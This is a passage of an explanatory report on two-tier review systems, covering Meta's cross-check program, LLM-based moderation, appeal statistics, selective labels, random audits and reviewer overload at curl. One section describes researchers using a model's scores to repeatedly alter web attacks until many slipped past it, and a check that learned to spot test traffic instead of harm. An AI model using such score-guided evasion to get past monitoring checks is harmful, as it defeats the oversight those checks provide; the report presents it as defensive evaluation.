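The ranker belongs to *cross-check*, a program Meta created to prevent wrongful removals. The program became widely known in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, indicating that influential users were escaping Meta's normal enforcement. Meta then asked the Oversight Board to examine the program. The Board, an independent body that Meta had set up to review its moderation decisions, published its opinion in December 2022.

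Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. Even if 99% of those attempts were correct, a million a day would be wrong.

The true number may have been much higher. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1 in 10 removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake. At that rate, 100 million daily attempts would include 10 million mistakes, though Meta had cut back its automated enforcement by 2025. The report also says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users posted. This percentage is much smaller because Meta removes so little of what people post, but 0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million.

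Software errors can also affect many posts at once. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

### Who got extra review

Meta normally acts as soon as its software or a reviewer decides that a post breaks the rules. Under its cross-check program, the post stays up while other people review that decision.

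One part of the program guaranteed this extra review to accounts on special lists, which included governments, news organizations, businesses, advertisers, celebrities and accounts that Meta had often penalized by mistake. When deciding whom to include, Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake, which amounts to counting its own embarrassment as part of the loss in the escalation formula.

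The other part, which Meta introduced in 2021 and extended to all users in early 2022, used the ranker to pick posts from any account, but the regional teams had to review posts from the listed accounts first. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, it dropped out of the queue and Meta carried out its original decision.

A post from a listed account could go through up to five reviews:

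1. Software or a general reviewer decided that the post broke the rules.
2. A regional team checked the decision.
3. The Early Response Team checked it again.
4. That team could consult Meta's policy, communications and legal staff.
5. Senior executives could make the final decision.

If reviewers at any stage found the post acceptable, it stayed up and the process ended, so Meta could remove a post only if every stage it reached agreed. Suppose the second and third stages each recognized 90% of real violations and made their mistakes independently. They would both recognize only 81% of the violations that the first stage had correctly flagged, and the other 19% would stay up permanently. Meta accepted this kind of risk, telling the Board that preventing wrongful removals from this group generally mattered more to it than limiting views of harmful posts, because of "the perception of censorship."

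The higher tiers had more authority but not always more knowledge. The Early Response Team had no language or regional expertise, so it relied on translations and background information from the regional teams. Cross-check sent only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had identified for enforcement to reviewers with this wider discretion. At 100 million enforcement attempts a day, that would be roughly 10,000 items a day.

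Meta had a separate system that exempted certain accounts from particular rules, mostly those on spam and impersonation. It applied about a thousand exemptions a day.

### How long posts stayed up

Meta took more than five days on average to reach a decision on a post from a listed account. The average was about 12 days for users in the United States and 17 for those in Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta said that low-severity posts waited longest. It also acknowledged that posts get most of their views when they are new, so much of the harm had probably happened by the time reviewers reached a decision.

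In one extreme case, the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without their consent. The video stayed up for more than a day, and an internal review found that users had viewed it 56 million times. Meta blamed the delay in removing it on a backlog.

Meta judged cross-check partly by its *overturn rate*, the share of posts that the extra reviewers found acceptable after the first stage judged that they broke the rules. For listed accounts, this rate varied between 30% and 90% over about a year. At 30%, 7 of every 10 posts that Meta left up during review broke the rules.

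A high overturn rate is also ambiguous. The first stage may have made many mistakes, or the later reviewers may have been too lenient or applied exceptions that the first stage couldn't use. Meta did not show the Oversight Board that it tracked whether decisions under cross-check were more accurate than ordinary ones.

For posts that the ranker picked, reviewers overturned about 80% of decisions in February 2022 and 70% that spring. This suggests that the ranker was good at finding mistakes. It also suggests that many of the posts that dropped out of the queue were harmless, and Meta removed them anyway because it had too few reviewers. Mistakes may have been somewhat less common among those posts, since reviewers checked the highest-ranked posts first.

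### What the Board recommended and what Meta changed

One of the Board's 32 recommendations was to remove or hide a post during further review if the first assessment found a severe violation. This would have prevented most of the views of Neymar's video. But some people would lose access to legitimate posts for a few days, which is easier to justify for intimate images than for rude jokes.

The Board also wanted Meta to employ enough reviewers to check every post it selected for extra review. It asked for a separate queue for people such as journalists and human rights activists, so that they wouldn't compete with Meta's business partners for reviewers' time. It recommended that Meta remove protection from commercial accounts that frequently broke the rules and publish data on how well the program worked.

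Meta agreed to separate business interests from human rights where possible, but argued that some accounts belong in both categories. It also agreed to use reviewers who speak the relevant language wherever it could. It published the categories of listed accounts but not the detailed criteria, because it feared people would manipulate them. For similar reasons, it refused to let users apply to be listed. Meta reported that it had sped up decisions and reduced the risk of backlogs.

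Some changes began before the Board's opinion. In 2022, Meta set general criteria for the lists and made most places on them expire after a year, except those of governments and politicians. Turner (2025) writes in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend cross-check to more users. Meta then invested more in a system called Dynamic-Multi Review, which is meant to reduce wrongful removals on a large scale while still leaving sensitive posts about subjects such as activism and journalism to the most specialized reviewers.

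### Language models replace many reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems use large language models. Meta said that in early tests, one system stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much sexual solicitation as reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

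People still make some decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and puts a model in charge only if it consistently does better than the existing system.

*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that language models had already replaced half of Meta's human reviews. For some kinds of content, Meta expected them to handle nine out of ten reviews by the end of the year. Meta claims that the models make 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

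Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, a model with Meta's claimed advantages would correctly remove 990 posts and wrongly remove 87. Its precision would be about 92%, compared with 90% for the human reviewers. That is a useful improvement, especially for a cheaper system, but someone would still need to correct the 87 wrongful removals.

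Some employees describe a worse situation. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes interviews that the Guardian published in November, in which employees said Meta had reduced moderation to "skeleton teams" and disbanded some teams completely. They said the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly remove posts. Users also find it harder to get a mistake fixed, even if they know someone at the company. Meta rejected the criticism and repeated its figures of 13% and 10%.

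Both accounts could be true. Suppose a model makes 20% fewer mistakes than people on the 90% of posts that are easiest for it, and 50% more on the other 10%. If people make mistakes at the same rate on both groups, the model makes 13% fewer overall. The average would look good even if users who write in certain languages were treated much worse. The employees' accounts don't show how common such problems are, since staff are more likely to hear about cases that went wrong. Separate results for each language and type of content would be much more informative.

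Replacing reviewers could also make the models harder to correct. According to heise online, Meta trained them partly on decisions people made in appeals. If people decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer new examples showing where the models go wrong.

The Oversight Board has cautiously welcomed the new systems. In March, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the systems could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in less common languages and spare people from looking at disturbing material. But they warned that AI still handles sarcasm, humor and coded language poorly, and may not keep up in a crisis. They asked Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight.

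On October 1, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how platforms should use language models for moderation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites public comment on how to route posts, when to escalate them to people and how to audit the models. The Board has had confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to check claims that outsiders can't.

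### Appeals as a route to human review

In an appeal, the person affected starts the escalation. It doesn't depend on low classifier confidence or a risky category of post, so an appeal can correct a mistake that the classifier made with complete confidence. However, the appeal comes only after the post has been removed.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to complain about moderation decisions. Article 20, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means." Verfassungsblog (2024), a site about constitutional law, argues that this wording may allow software to handle individual complaints while people supervise the process.

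Users who are still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives figures for both stages, and Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, analyzes more recent data from the largest platforms:

| Type of appeal | Period | Number | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
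| Complaint to the platform | First two years of the rules | 165 million | 30% |
| Complaint to the platform | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Independent dispute body | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% |
| Independent dispute body | Second half of 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |

These figures count removals by software and by people together, so they can't show which are more often wrong. They also combine very different services. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users complained about, YouTube reversed 9.6%, and Google Shopping reversed 90.3%.

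The 85.5% figure probably exaggerates how often the platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based dispute body whose rulings platforms don't have to obey, decides in the user's favor if a platform doesn't supply the material needed to judge a case. Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* reports that the centre issued more than 7,000 of these default decisions in the year to March 2026. Where the centre examined removed posts, it overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions.

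A platform can reverse 30% of the removals that users appeal even if a much smaller share of all its removals were wrong. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If 40% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 10% of the others do, the platform receives 130 appeals. It should grant 40 of them, or 31%, even though only 10% of its removals were wrong. The other 60 users whose posts it wrongly removed never appeal, so their posts stay down.

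Some people also appeal without good reason, which takes time away from other cases. According to Maynard, large platforms imposed about 1.65 million suspensions for repeated, clearly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025. YouTube imposed more than 90% of these suspensions.

### Harmful posts that nobody appeals

Appeals by a post's author can reveal wrongful removals, but not harmful posts that stay up. The European rules partly make up for this by letting people who report a post challenge a platform's decision to keep it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists these cases among the disputes the centre accepts.

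The center reviewed more than 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. In one group of cases, Instagram left up comments comparing Black footballers to monkeys after a Champions League match (Euronews, 2026).

These rates don't show how much hate speech the platforms miss overall. Campaign groups submitted many of the cases, and probably chose posts they thought clearly broke the rules. More importantly, a post can enter this process only if someone sees it, recognizes the harm and reports it. If people share racist posts in a private group where every member approves of them, the platform may never receive a report, let alone an appeal.

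## What does the first check miss, and how can anyone tell?

A first check can miss a harmful case because its developers never trained it on anything similar, or because the cases have changed since its training. Someone may also have altered the case to get past the check. The harm may also come from several cases together, each of which looks harmless on its own.

### Change, adaptation and scattered harm

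*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested automated screening of the requests that browsers and other programs send to websites. One tool tested was a June 2021 release of a free set of rules for blocking attacks. It came out six months before the public learned of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. An older, more general rule happened to block every Log4Shell attack in one part of a request, but the rules blocked only 2% of the attacks in another part. A release from October 2026 blocks the attacks in both parts.

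Sometimes the check itself changes. Jev, the cheap model from the study of automated grading, runs on its developer's computers. In October 2026, the developer began giving a new version to customers who hadn't asked for a particular one. On 500 fixed test requests, the update moved 19 of Jev's scores across the 50% mark. A company that had chosen its threshold for the old version would have needed to retest that threshold.

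People who want to get past a check can learn from its decisions. Kisielewicz and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly altered attacks, using Jev's scores as a guide. The program got 43 of 99 attacks past Jev within 300 tries each. Many of these successes were partly luck, because Jev's answers vary. When the researchers submitted the same requests again, Jev escalated them 60% of the time. Hiding the scores and limiting the number of attempts might make such a search harder, but the researchers didn't test this.

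Harm spread over several cases is hard to detect with any check that scores each case separately. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users is planning a fraud, and those users are twice as likely as others to send a certain kind of message. After one such message, the chance that its sender is planning a fraud is 0.2%. After ten from the same user, it is about 51%, if each message adds independent evidence. A check that scores messages one at a time would clear all ten. Scoring whole accounts as well would help, unless the person uses several accounts.

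### A test with unfamiliar attacks

To test how first checks handle new kinds of attack, Kisielewicz and colleagues inserted known attacks from seven families into recordings of real web browsing, so that harmful and harmless requests looked alike apart from the attack. They removed one family at a time from all the data they used to train and adjust a check, then measured how many attacks from that family the check escalated. They set each check's threshold to escalate about 5% of harmless requests.

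The checks had the most trouble with path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files that a website isn't supposed to share. The table shows the share of the same traversal attacks that three trained checks escalated:

| First check | Trained on traversal and other attacks | Trained only on other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of short character sequences | 97.3% | 2.1% |
| Laya, a small decision model | 99.3% | 31.1% |
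| ModernBERT, a small language model | 99.8% | 55.4% |

The researchers trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data, which contained no traversal attacks. Every run escalated at least 98.4% of familiar attacks, but the share of traversal attacks escalated ranged from 50% to 81% across runs. A company that tested only on familiar attacks would have had no warning of this problem.

ModernBERT also made many of its mistakes with high confidence. In the ten runs, it gave between 37% and 60% of the traversal attacks a probability of less than 5% of being an attack, so a rule that escalates uncertain cases would miss many of them. The researchers tried a separate test of how closely each request resembled the training data. This raised the share of traversal attacks escalated in one run from 81% to 87%, but made little difference for other families.

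Jev did much better. It escalated at least 97.6% of every family, as did Clef, a similar model from the internet company Cloudflare. The researchers hadn't trained either one on attacks. But for a service with ten million requests a day, Jev would cost about $93,000 a year, so a company might want to put something even cheaper in front of it. In the cascades that the researchers tested, a first stage passed the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, which then decided what to escalate to the expert tier:

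| First stage | Unfamiliar traversal attacks escalated to the expert tier |
|---|---|
| Statistical model of short character sequences | 19% |
| ModernBERT | 79% |
| Fixed rules | 97% |
| None (Jev checks everything) | 99% |

On attacks that exploit 423 software flaws from 2025 and 2026, the cascade with fixed rules escalated 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone. The cascade escalated only 29% of the login bypasses, because such requests often look like ordinary use. So even if fixed rules seem almost as good as having Jev check everything, a company should test its first stage on several kinds of unfamiliar case before relying on it.

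Jev's results may be too favorable, because the seven attack families are public and its developer may have included them in its training data. Jev did escalate all nine attacks that exploit flaws published after its release, but with so few examples the true rate could be as low as 66%. The study also didn't test whether an expert tier would recognize the attacks it received.

### Why a company's records hide its misses

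In the example of 100,000 cases, the expert reviews the 5,090 that the first check flagged and identifies about 86 as harmful. Those are the only harmful cases in the company's records, and the first check flagged all of them, so its recall appears to be 100% whether it missed 5 harmful cases or 500.

Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label such as "harmful" or "harmless." *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether that person would return for trial.

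The problem also makes it hard to compare a new check with an old one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes his work for a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide on small loans. If the model would have rejected a loan that an employee had approved, the company could look up whether the borrower had repaid it. But when an employee had rejected a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to look up.

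A company with a cascade has the same difficulty. Suppose it runs a new first check on its old cases, and the new check flags 1,000 that the old one cleared. The company can tell from its records which known harmful cases the new check would miss, but not how many of those 1,000 are harmful. Because the old check has a recall of 100% on its own records, the new one can at best match it. For a fair comparison, an expert has to review cases that only the new check flagged.

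A company can also run a random trial. D'Amour explains that by randomly assigning cases to two working systems, the company can measure the difference in their performance without knowing how many cases both would miss. With 50,000 cases in each group, each system in the example would catch about 43 harmful ones. But even if the systems were equally good, their totals would differ by ten or more about a third of the time, so the company would need far more cases to detect a modest improvement.

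### How medicine corrects for missing labels

Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients who screen positive go on to a definitive test. They call the resulting error *verification bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it makes a test's recall and false-alarm rate both look higher than they are. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

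Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

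But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If cancer is equally common among the rest, the scan missed about 50 cancers, not 5. The same reasoning raises the number it detected from 50 to about 67. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

This correction assumes that doctors chose patients for biopsy based only on their scans. If they also chose people with worrying symptoms, cancer would probably be less common among those they didn't choose, and the scan's recall would be higher than 57%.

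The correction also depends heavily on a few cases. The corrected recall would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no missed cases. They calculate that a single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

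### How retraining can preserve the gap

Retraining the first check on the expert's decisions may not correct its misses. If the check clears threats written in a new slang, the expert never sees them, so they don't appear in the new training data as threats. Adding cleared cases to the data and labeling them harmless makes the problem worse, because it trains the check to treat the slang as safe. As the slang spreads, the check misses more threats, but its recorded recall is still 100%. The IRS audits some tax returns at random partly to avoid this problem.

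Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. That can't work if the sample contains no threats in the new slang, since there are none to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail when labels are selective, even if the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions.

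Training only on selected cases can also teach a model something false. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which patients needed a procedure to restore its blood flow. The training data covered only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test.

The researchers scored the models by how often they ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 among patients who had the invasive test, and between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than guessing, among untested patients. For the untested group, the researchers had to use a different outcome, serious heart problems or death within 30 days, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

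The researchers' explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal recording for an invasive test only if they have another reason for concern, such as severe symptoms. Many of the tested patients with normal recordings therefore have heart disease, and a model given only the recordings can learn to treat a normal one as a sign of disease. Similarly, if innocent-looking posts on a social platform reached experts only after many complaints, a classifier trained on the text of those posts might learn to treat innocent-looking text as suspicious.

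Schubert and colleagues trained models to detect only the kinds of heart disease that show up clearly in the recordings. These models scored between 0.68 and 0.71 among untested patients. It may therefore be better to train a first check only on harm it can detect from the information it receives, and to use other methods to detect other harm.

### How little a random audit can prove

A random audit avoids the problem of selective labels because the expert reviews a random sample of the cleared cases. But when misses are rare, a small audit reveals little. In the 100,000-case example, the first check clears 94,910 cases, 5 of which are harmful. If an expert reviews 1,000 of them and judges each one correctly, the audit has a 95% chance of finding no harmful cases.

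That result is also consistent with a first check that misses most harmful cases. If 0.3% of cleared cases were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore treat 0.3% as the upper limit on the harmful share, at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* describes this as the *rule of three*, which sets the limit at 3 ÷ *n* when a sample of *n* cases contains no harmful ones. For the 94,910 cleared cases, a 0.3% rate would mean about 285 misses. The first check flagged 95 harmful cases, so its recall could be as low as 95 out of 380, or 25%.

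In the other 5% of audits, the expert finds at least one harmful case. If the expert finds one in 1,000, the estimated total is about 95 misses, 19 times the true number.

To show that the first check missed no more than 10 cases, a recall of at least 90%, the expert would have to review about 22,600 cleared cases and find no misses. At $10 each, that would cost $226,000, over four times as much as running the whole two-tier system. An audit that large would also have a 74% chance of finding at least one of the 5 real misses, and then it could no longer show that recall was at least 90%. If the company has 100,000 new cases every day, it can instead combine the results of small daily audits, provided the miss rate stays about the same.

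Lawyers run similar audits when they use software to search large collections of documents for a court case. They use the term *elusion* for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. A low figure can be misleading, since an elusion of 0.3% in the example would mean a recall of only 25%.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, warn against repeatedly estimating recall and stopping as soon as the estimate reaches the target. The true recall is then lower than the target on average, because the process tends to stop when the estimate is too high. Repeating an audit until one passes has the same weakness. A first check with 285 misses has a 5% chance of passing a 1,000-case audit with no harmful cases found, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such audits.

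These calculations assume that the expert makes no mistakes. But the expert in the example wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, so an audit of 1,000 cases would produce about 10 false alarms. If the company counted these as real misses, they would suggest about 950 misses and a recall of 9%. A company should therefore have several experts confirm each apparent miss before counting it.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

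A company can audit more of the cases that the first check almost flagged, rather than choosing all cases with equal probability. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends sorting posts into groups by classifier score, drawing a random sample from each group and weighting each group's result by the group's size. The resulting estimate is correct on average even if the classifier is bad, though it is less precise.

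Suppose that 4 of the 5 misses are among the 4,910 cleared cases with the highest scores, and the other is among the remaining 90,000. The expert still reviews 1,000 cases, but takes 800 from the first group and 200 from the second:

| | High-scoring cleared cases | Other cleared cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 4,910 | 90,000 |
| Harmful cases | 4 | 1 |
| Cases reviewed | 800 | 200 |
| Number of cases each reviewed case represents | About 6 | 450 |

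The chance of finding at least one miss rises from 5% to 51%. To correct for the uneven sampling, the company counts each harmful case the expert finds as many times as the last row shows. Without this reweighting, it would greatly overestimate the miss rate.

However, the audit provides less information about the low-scoring cases. Even if the expert finds no harmful cases among the 200 reviewed, the low-scoring group could still contain as many as 1,350. ModernBERT's confident mistakes on traversal attacks would have had similarly low scores. Sampling near the threshold is good for finding ordinary mistakes, but a company also needs a large sample of low-scoring cases to look for unfamiliar kinds of harm.

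Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. Every day, the system estimates what share of views went to posts that break a particular rule. A post's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by its risk score. The system adds a small constant to the score so that any viewed post can be selected. For three kinds of violation, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking posts as samples chosen by views alone.

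Dobi and colleagues tested the method's weaknesses in simulations. When they made the risk scores much less accurate, the margin of error grew by 63%, but the estimates remained right on average. The margin grew more when the sampling favored high scores too strongly. In the most extreme version they tried, it was 2.9 times as wide as in the standard version, because a harmful post with a low score was very unlikely to be sampled but counted heavily if it was.

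Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, and people check some of the labels. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review, so Pinterest can afford to sample 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day. Dobi and colleagues warn that if 0.1% of views go to harmful posts, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would nearly double the estimate of that share. A language model may also miss the same harmful posts as the first check.

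### Planting cases with known answers

A company can measure recall directly by running the first check on cases it already knows are harmful. If the check flags 190 of 200, its recall on cases like these is 95%, with a plausible range of about 91% to 97%. This estimate is far more precise than the one from the 1,000-case audit, and the expert doesn't have to review any cleared cases.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how airports test the staff who examine X-ray images of luggage. Software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into some of the images, which gives staff practice with threats they almost never encounter and identifies those who need to improve. Many countries require airports to do this.

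The method depends on the planted cases resembling real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some of the airport images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less useful. Planted cases can also be too similar to the check's training data. Testing ModernBERT with the attack families it was trained on would have shown a recall of at least 98% without revealing its weakness on traversal. At least some planted cases should therefore come from people who don't know what the training data contained, as when Apollo Research kept some of its artificial attacks secret from Anthropic.

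A check may also learn to recognize the test instead of the harm. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested for this by copying some attack requests and replacing the attack with an ordinary value, which made the copies harmless. ModernBERT, trained on attacks that exploited older software flaws, escalated 99% of attacks on recent flaws but also 89% of the harmless copies. Another model escalated 93% of the recent attacks without access to the part of the request where an attack would usually be. Both models had learned what requests from a security scanner look like. Planting harmless copies alongside the harmful cases helps reveal this mistake.

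### Incidents, complaints and other independent signals

Some misses are discovered without an audit, for example when a customer disputes a payment, a website goes down, or a cancer appears between screenings. Like appeals, these signals don't depend on the first check's score, but somebody has to notice the harm and connect it to a cleared case. Dobi and colleagues point out that people don't report harmful posts they were looking for. At Pinterest, how much harmful content people saw was only weakly related to the number of confirmed reports.

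When two sources of information are independent, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. This is the *capture-recapture* method, which biologists developed to count wild animals. *No one data source captures all* uses it to estimate how many deaths of mothers in an Indonesian province were missing from official reports. The formula is:

Total harmful cases = cases from source 1 × cases from source 2 ÷ cases in both

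In the 100,000-case example, the two tiers together catch 86 of the 100 harmful cases. Suppose complaints reveal 20 harmful cases, 17 of which the system had also caught. The estimated total is 86 × 20 ÷ 17, or about 101, very close to the true 100. But if users and the system both tend to notice the most obvious harm, the system might have caught 19 of those 20. The estimate would then fall to about 91, and the system would appear to have missed 5 harmful cases instead of 14.

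The formula can also give a number that is far too high, or no number at all, if the system blocks posts before anyone sees them. Users can't complain about posts they never saw, so there is little or no overlap between blocked posts and complaints. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* cites advice to use at least three sources, because two may be related, and notes that some cases don't appear in any source.

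Making one of the sources a random sample guarantees that it is independent of the other. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach using hospital reports of breast cancers that had returned after treatment. The reports were incomplete, so staff also examined the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. To estimate the total, the researchers count every known case once and scale up the cases that only the random sample revealed.

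For a cascade, this means a random audit of cleared cases, though a small sample will usually find no misses when they are rare. Complaints and incidents can help reviewers decide where to look, but they can't replace the random sample. After confirming a miss, a company can search its cleared cases for similar ones and have an expert review them, which may reveal a category of harm that the first check had been letting through.

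## What goes wrong once a case reaches the expert?

An expert can still approve a harmful case that the first check correctly flagged, as happened with the one code change that caused an incident in Vercel's experiment. The expert's recall and speed depend on which cases the first check sends and how it presents them. The calculations so far assume instead that the expert catches 90% of harmful cases, regardless of how many cases arrive or how rare the harmful ones are.

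### Why a few more false alarms can cause long delays

Cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a queue can form even if the experts have enough time on average. The length of the wait depends on *utilization*, the share of the experts' working time that reviews take up. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random, review times vary at random and one expert takes the cases in order. If utilization is u, the average wait before a review starts is:

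Average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × average review time

| Utilization | Average wait, in review times |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Suppose the first check in the 100,000-case example starts flagging 6% of harmless cases instead of 5%. The expert tier now receives 6,089 cases instead of 5,090, an increase of about 20%. If utilization was 80%, it rises to about 96%, and the average wait grows from 4 review times to about 22. At a false-alarm rate above 6.3%, cases arrive faster than the experts can review them, and the backlog keeps growing.

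Larger teams have shorter waits. If ten experts share one queue, the same change still increases the wait tenfold, from about 0.2 review times to 2.

Two first checks with almost the same accuracy can create very different amounts of work for human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one system needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. A review team that was busy 75% of the time with the second system would be busy 99% of the time with the first.

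Sometimes the delay itself causes damage, as when harmful posts stayed up for days in Meta's cross-check queue. Experts may also deal with a backlog by reading faster, which is likely to make them miss more.

### How AI-found bugs overloaded curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Outside researchers look for security flaws in it, and a small team reviews every report they send. The researchers and their tools are in effect the first check, and the team is the expert tier.

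The curl project used to pay for valid reports, which attracted many worthless ones written by AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried making people declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts. Criticizing them publicly helped a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

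The number of reports then dropped substantially. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, was unsure how much of the drop was due to ending the payments, because the project had also switched reporting sites. The project returned to the old site on March 1, still without payments.

After that, the number of reports rose again, but this time most were good. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, the team confirmed 15% to 16% of the reports as security flaws. When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed."

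Better reports meant more work, because for each real flaw the team has to confirm the problem, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. He was working more than ever and worried about his teammates. The reports also came in bursts. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) mentions receiving 18 in 24 hours. Two years earlier, the project had taken two months to receive that many.

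Greater precision therefore doesn't always reduce the experts' workload. It helps in the 100,000-case example, where they spend almost all their time on false alarms, but it helps much less if a better tool also finds many more real problems and each one takes a long time to fix.

### Pauses, priorities and caps

The curl team accepted no security reports in July 2026. The pause gave people a rest but only postponed many of the reports, and the team delayed its next release by two weeks, partly to deal with them. In October, Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers were still overloaded.

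On October 26, the project started handling flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg says the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. But attackers can also read about the less severe flaws before a fix is available, and it is too early to know whether enough volunteers will help.

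Judging severity quickly lets a team put urgent cases first. In September, curl's team confirmed a serious flaw within hours of receiving the report and released a fix two weeks ahead of schedule.

A company with its own first check can also cap the number of cases it escalates. In the example with a 6% false-alarm rate, a cap of 5,090 would restore the original workload by leaving out 999 cases. If the company chose those cases at random, it would miss about 16 of the 95 harmful cases that the first check had flagged. Leaving out the lowest-scoring cases should miss fewer. Either way, the cap reduces delays but misses more harmful cases, and misses are harder to notice than delays. The company's random audits should therefore include the cases it left out.

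### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers who almost never see a harmful case become more likely to miss one. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

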